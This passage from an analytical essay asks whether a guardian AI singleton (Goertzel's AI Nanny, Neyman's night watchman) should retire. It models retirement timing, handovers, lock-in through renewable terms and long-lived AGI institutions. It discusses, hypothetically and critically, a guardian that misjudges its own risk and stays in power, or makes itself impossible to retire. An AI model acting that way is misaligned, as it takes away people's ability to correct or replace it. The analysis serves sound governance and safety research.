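which gives t = 25 × log₂ 50 ≈ 141. Until then, the blocker prevents more risk than it adds, and afterwards it adds more than it prevents. A threat-blocker should therefore retire after about 141 years. The table shows the total risk for different retirement dates.

| Blocker retires after | Risk of catastrophe over 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 0 years, because nobody builds it | 30% |
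| 50 years | 9.5% |
| 100 years | 4.2% |
| 141 years | 3.5% |
| 200 years | 4.1% |
| Never | 18% |

Whether a blocker retires a few decades early or late makes little difference. One that never retires is better than no blocker, but about five times as dangerous as one that retires on time. A singleton whose mandate is to avoid giving up its advantage would stay despite that danger.

If the outside risk never fell, it would always be 50 times the threat-blocker's own, and the threat-blocker should not retire either. It also should not retire if the outside risk fell but levelled off above 0.02 per cent a year. Whether a threat-blocker needs a permanent advantage therefore depends on how dangerous the future will be, which nobody can work out from the wording of its mandate.

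### Whether the danger will pass

The time of perils hypothesis is the hope that humanity faces a limited period of high risk, followed by much safer centuries. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the arguments for it. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's work, the hypothesis requires the period of high risk to last fewer than 50 centuries and the risk afterwards to be below 1 per cent a century. The blocker in the example has a higher risk than that, about 2 per cent a century, so it should retire once the perils are over. But if the perils lasted 50 centuries, it would have a 63 per cent chance of going wrong during them.

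Thorstad finds the arguments for the hypothesis unconvincing. One is that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom, and that the risk will become very low once wisdom catches up. He objects that nobody has made this argument precise. He also suggests that arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak to show that the future will be as safe as the hypothesis requires.

A guardian AI could make the world much safer, but it could supply what those arguments lack only if it left behind defences that work without it, such as the sensors and sterilisers. If the world is safe only while the guardian is running, the risk without a blocker has not fallen, and the guardian cannot retire.

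Readers commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* debate an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which risk falls much as it does in the example. The model assumes that research into safety technology reduces risk exponentially, and fast enough for this to happen. Goertzel expects the opposite, because he thinks destruction will keep getting easier. On its own, this would favor a permanent Nanny, but he gives the Nanny a time limit because he considers a permanent or very long constraint on new technology undesirable.

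### Handing over control

Goertzel chose the name "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But his AI Nanny would leave by handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI, which people would probably find even harder to overrule. So although the Nanny would give up its advantage, its successor would hold one at least as great.

Goertzel says he has no idea what would happen next, and that this is the point, because people would understand their options much better after 200 years of research. If they still hadn't solved the hard problems, they could launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred years, or give it a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. If they solved the problems after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thinks they could be patient, because a working Nanny would keep them alive and reasonably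 happy. But with a 0.02 per cent chance of going wrong each year, the Nanny would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of going wrong during the wait. *Nanny AI* also lists an alternative to a fixed period, a mandate that ends when people meet certain conditions. This could avoid the delay, but somebody would have to decide whether people had met the conditions.

Neyman sets no end date for his night watchman, and under his consensus rule it stays in place if the major powers do nothing or fail to agree. The table below compares the exits.

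| Exit | What happens if people do nothing | Who is supreme afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The Nanny's time limit | The Nanny hands over within 200 years | A more intelligent AI |
| Amending the watchman | It keeps its old duties | The watchman, with new duties |
| Retiring the watchman | It stays in place | Nobody, unless the powers install a successor |

One reader of Neyman's proposal pointed out that the terms of a negotiated exit depend on each country's fallback, meaning what it can expect if the talks fail. Today, countries can go to war as a last resort, but the watchman would forbid it. On Earth, the fallback might be the existing distribution of property, enforced by the watchman. A fallback for unclaimed resources in space is harder to choose. A country that did well under the fallback could also refuse every offer, and the consensus rule would then keep the watchman in office indefinitely.

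Neyman suggests that countries might eventually form a world government, much as the American states formed a union. The watchman would allow this if nobody used coercion. The new government might then agree to retire the watchman, but if it had no rivals, it would be a singleton too. Power would have passed from a machine to a government that voters might be able to replace, which could matter a great deal to the people living under it.

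A threat-blocker would sometimes have a reason to accept a successor even if the handover were dangerous. Suppose that a new guardian has a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of going wrong, half the old one's, but the handover carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The lower yearly risk makes up for the handover risk after about 100 years, so a threat-blocker that cared about later centuries would step down. The role of guardian would continue, but the first guardian would not need to keep it.

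### Who decides that the danger has passed

In the worked example, everybody knows the risks. A real blocker would have to estimate them, and it would probably have better information than anyone else because it watches the laboratories. It would also have to estimate the risk it poses itself. If it put that risk at 0.0002 per cent a year, a hundredth of the true figure, it would plan to retire after 307 years instead of 141. The extra 166 years would add about 3.3 percentage points of risk from the blocker and remove only about 0.7 points of outside risk.

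An honest blocker that judged itself accurately might still stay too long. Suppose it thinks the outside danger has probably vanished, but sees a 3 per cent chance that the danger is still 1 per cent a year. The average outside risk is then 0.03 per cent a year, which is higher than the blocker's own risk of 0.02 per cent, so the blocker should stay. It could retire only once it put the chance that the danger remains below 2 per cent.

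It would be difficult to tell whether the threats had gone while the blocker was still at work, because a century without a catastrophe could also mean that the blocker had stopped them all. The number of failed attempts would be better evidence. If one attempt in ten would succeed without a blocker, a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe without one means about one attempt every ten years, and the chance of seeing none in a century is less than 0.01 per cent. But would-be attackers may have given up because they expect the blocker to catch them, and might try again after it leaves.

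The blocker could test this by giving up one power at a time. For example, it might stop inspecting one kind of laboratory and intervene again if anyone there began to make a weapon. Outsiders could follow the results and decide whether the trial should continue. The trial would give them some basis for judging whether they still needed the blocker, though some doubt would remain.

### Short terms that grow longer

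A blocker with a short term might use it to secure a longer one. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls the general process "lock-in escape velocity". For example, the leaders of a world government could secure 10 years in power, use those years to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. If the terms kept doubling, seven of them would last 1,270 years in total, even though nobody at the start had planned to rule for more than a decade.

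Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains why leaders would hold on to power. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and giving it up may look reckless if fascists could take it later. If AI led to very rapid technological change, leaders would also need surveillance to guard against new biological weapons, and this could also secure their power. A guardian that feared an incompetent successor could reason the same way. However, Forethought allows that even a world dictator might choose to cede power, so supremacy makes permanence more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

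MacAskill thinks short, renewable terms can also help people make better decisions. A country with a lead in AI might pause its most advanced work for a month, realise it needed more time, and extend the pause. It might also invite the world's countries to a one-month constitutional convention, which could adopt a temporary constitution for a year. A reader objected that these increasingly long agreements could themselves gradually lead to lock-in, but added that people who deliberate may change their minds about what they want, unlike leaders who entrench themselves.

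Goertzel's relaunch could work in either way, depending on whether people choose it freely. If each 200-year term carried a 10 per cent chance that the Nanny would make itself impossible to retire, the chance of this happening within ten terms would be about 65 per cent. A renewable mandate can therefore become permanent even if each renewal looks sensible.

### How long an institution could last

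Bostrom gave only a brief reason for thinking a singleton might be perpetually stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make a much fuller case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursued a chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

They begin with why governments have fallen in the past. Foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, and soldiers or citizens rebelled. An institution that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies, unless it met aliens. Its AIs would not age, and it would not need human soldiers who might change sides. Ageing may matter less than the other causes, because an analysis they cite found that without it the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

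The institution would also have to preserve its goal. It could store the goal in an AI mind that could judge new situations, and keep copies all over the world. Copies also protect against small errors. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of getting a digit wrong and the institution goes by the majority, the chance of an error is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about 0.001 per cent. If AIs that had learned a great deal began to pursue a different goal, the institution could start up the original version and ask whether it approved of what they were doing.

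Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less certain about the AIs' goals, because they cannot rule out every way a goal might drift. An institution could reduce this danger by forbidding new philosophy or even halting technological progress, though this might stop it from leaving Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays also relied on societies that last for billions of years, and he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

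These claims are about what is feasible, and they assume an institution that wants to remain dominant. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could pursue its values until something outside stopped it "or until the values in question imply that they should stop". The methods that preserve an order to stay in power would work equally well for an order to give it up on a set date. An institution might also be stable against all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. Neyman's procedure for retiring the watchman would be another such source.

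But stability would make a drafting mistake much harder to correct. If the mandate had no retirement clause, or required a vote that no group of countries could win, the guardian might enforce that mistake for a million years.

Replacing the guardian would not necessarily prevent permanent rule by one set of values. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by Jess Riedel, who co-wrote the 2023 argument, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change. A line of guardians could keep the same values in force even if each one retired after 200 years. People who worry about permanent rule therefore have reason to consider what a successor inherits as well as when the present guardian leaves.

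### Threats that no agency can survive

Perhaps no advantage is strictly permanent. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, and a universal inevitable threat as one that does this to every possible agency. An agency may be able to delay such a threat, but not forever.

The end of the universe is the most likely candidate for ending the advantage. In a heat death, no usable energy would be left to process information. In a Big Rip, the expansion of space would tear everything apart, and in a Big Crunch, the universe would collapse. Some essential resource might run out earlier. The vacuum might also be unstable and decay naturally, producing a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy every agency it reached.

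If any of these threats is real, no agency can prevent every threat to its own existence. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes this ability, but Technically Exists concludes that singletons probably lack it. Taken literally, the definition would then exclude every possible singleton, so it makes more sense to count only threats that some agency could prevent.

The objection weakens the reduction argument less, because a defender of the argument can replace "permanent" with "as long as any agency can survive", which might mean trillions of years. People living under the guardian would hardly notice the difference.

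By definition, no agency could bring about a universal inevitable threat, because an agency that could cause the threat could also avoid it by choosing not to. Such a threat therefore gives a blocker no reason to suppress a rival. If a physics experiment could destroy the vacuum, a blocker could stop the experiment, but might need power over the laboratory to do so. No amount of power over other agents would help it against natural vacuum decay, so even a guardian without rivals may be unable to fulfil a mandate to stop every existential threat.
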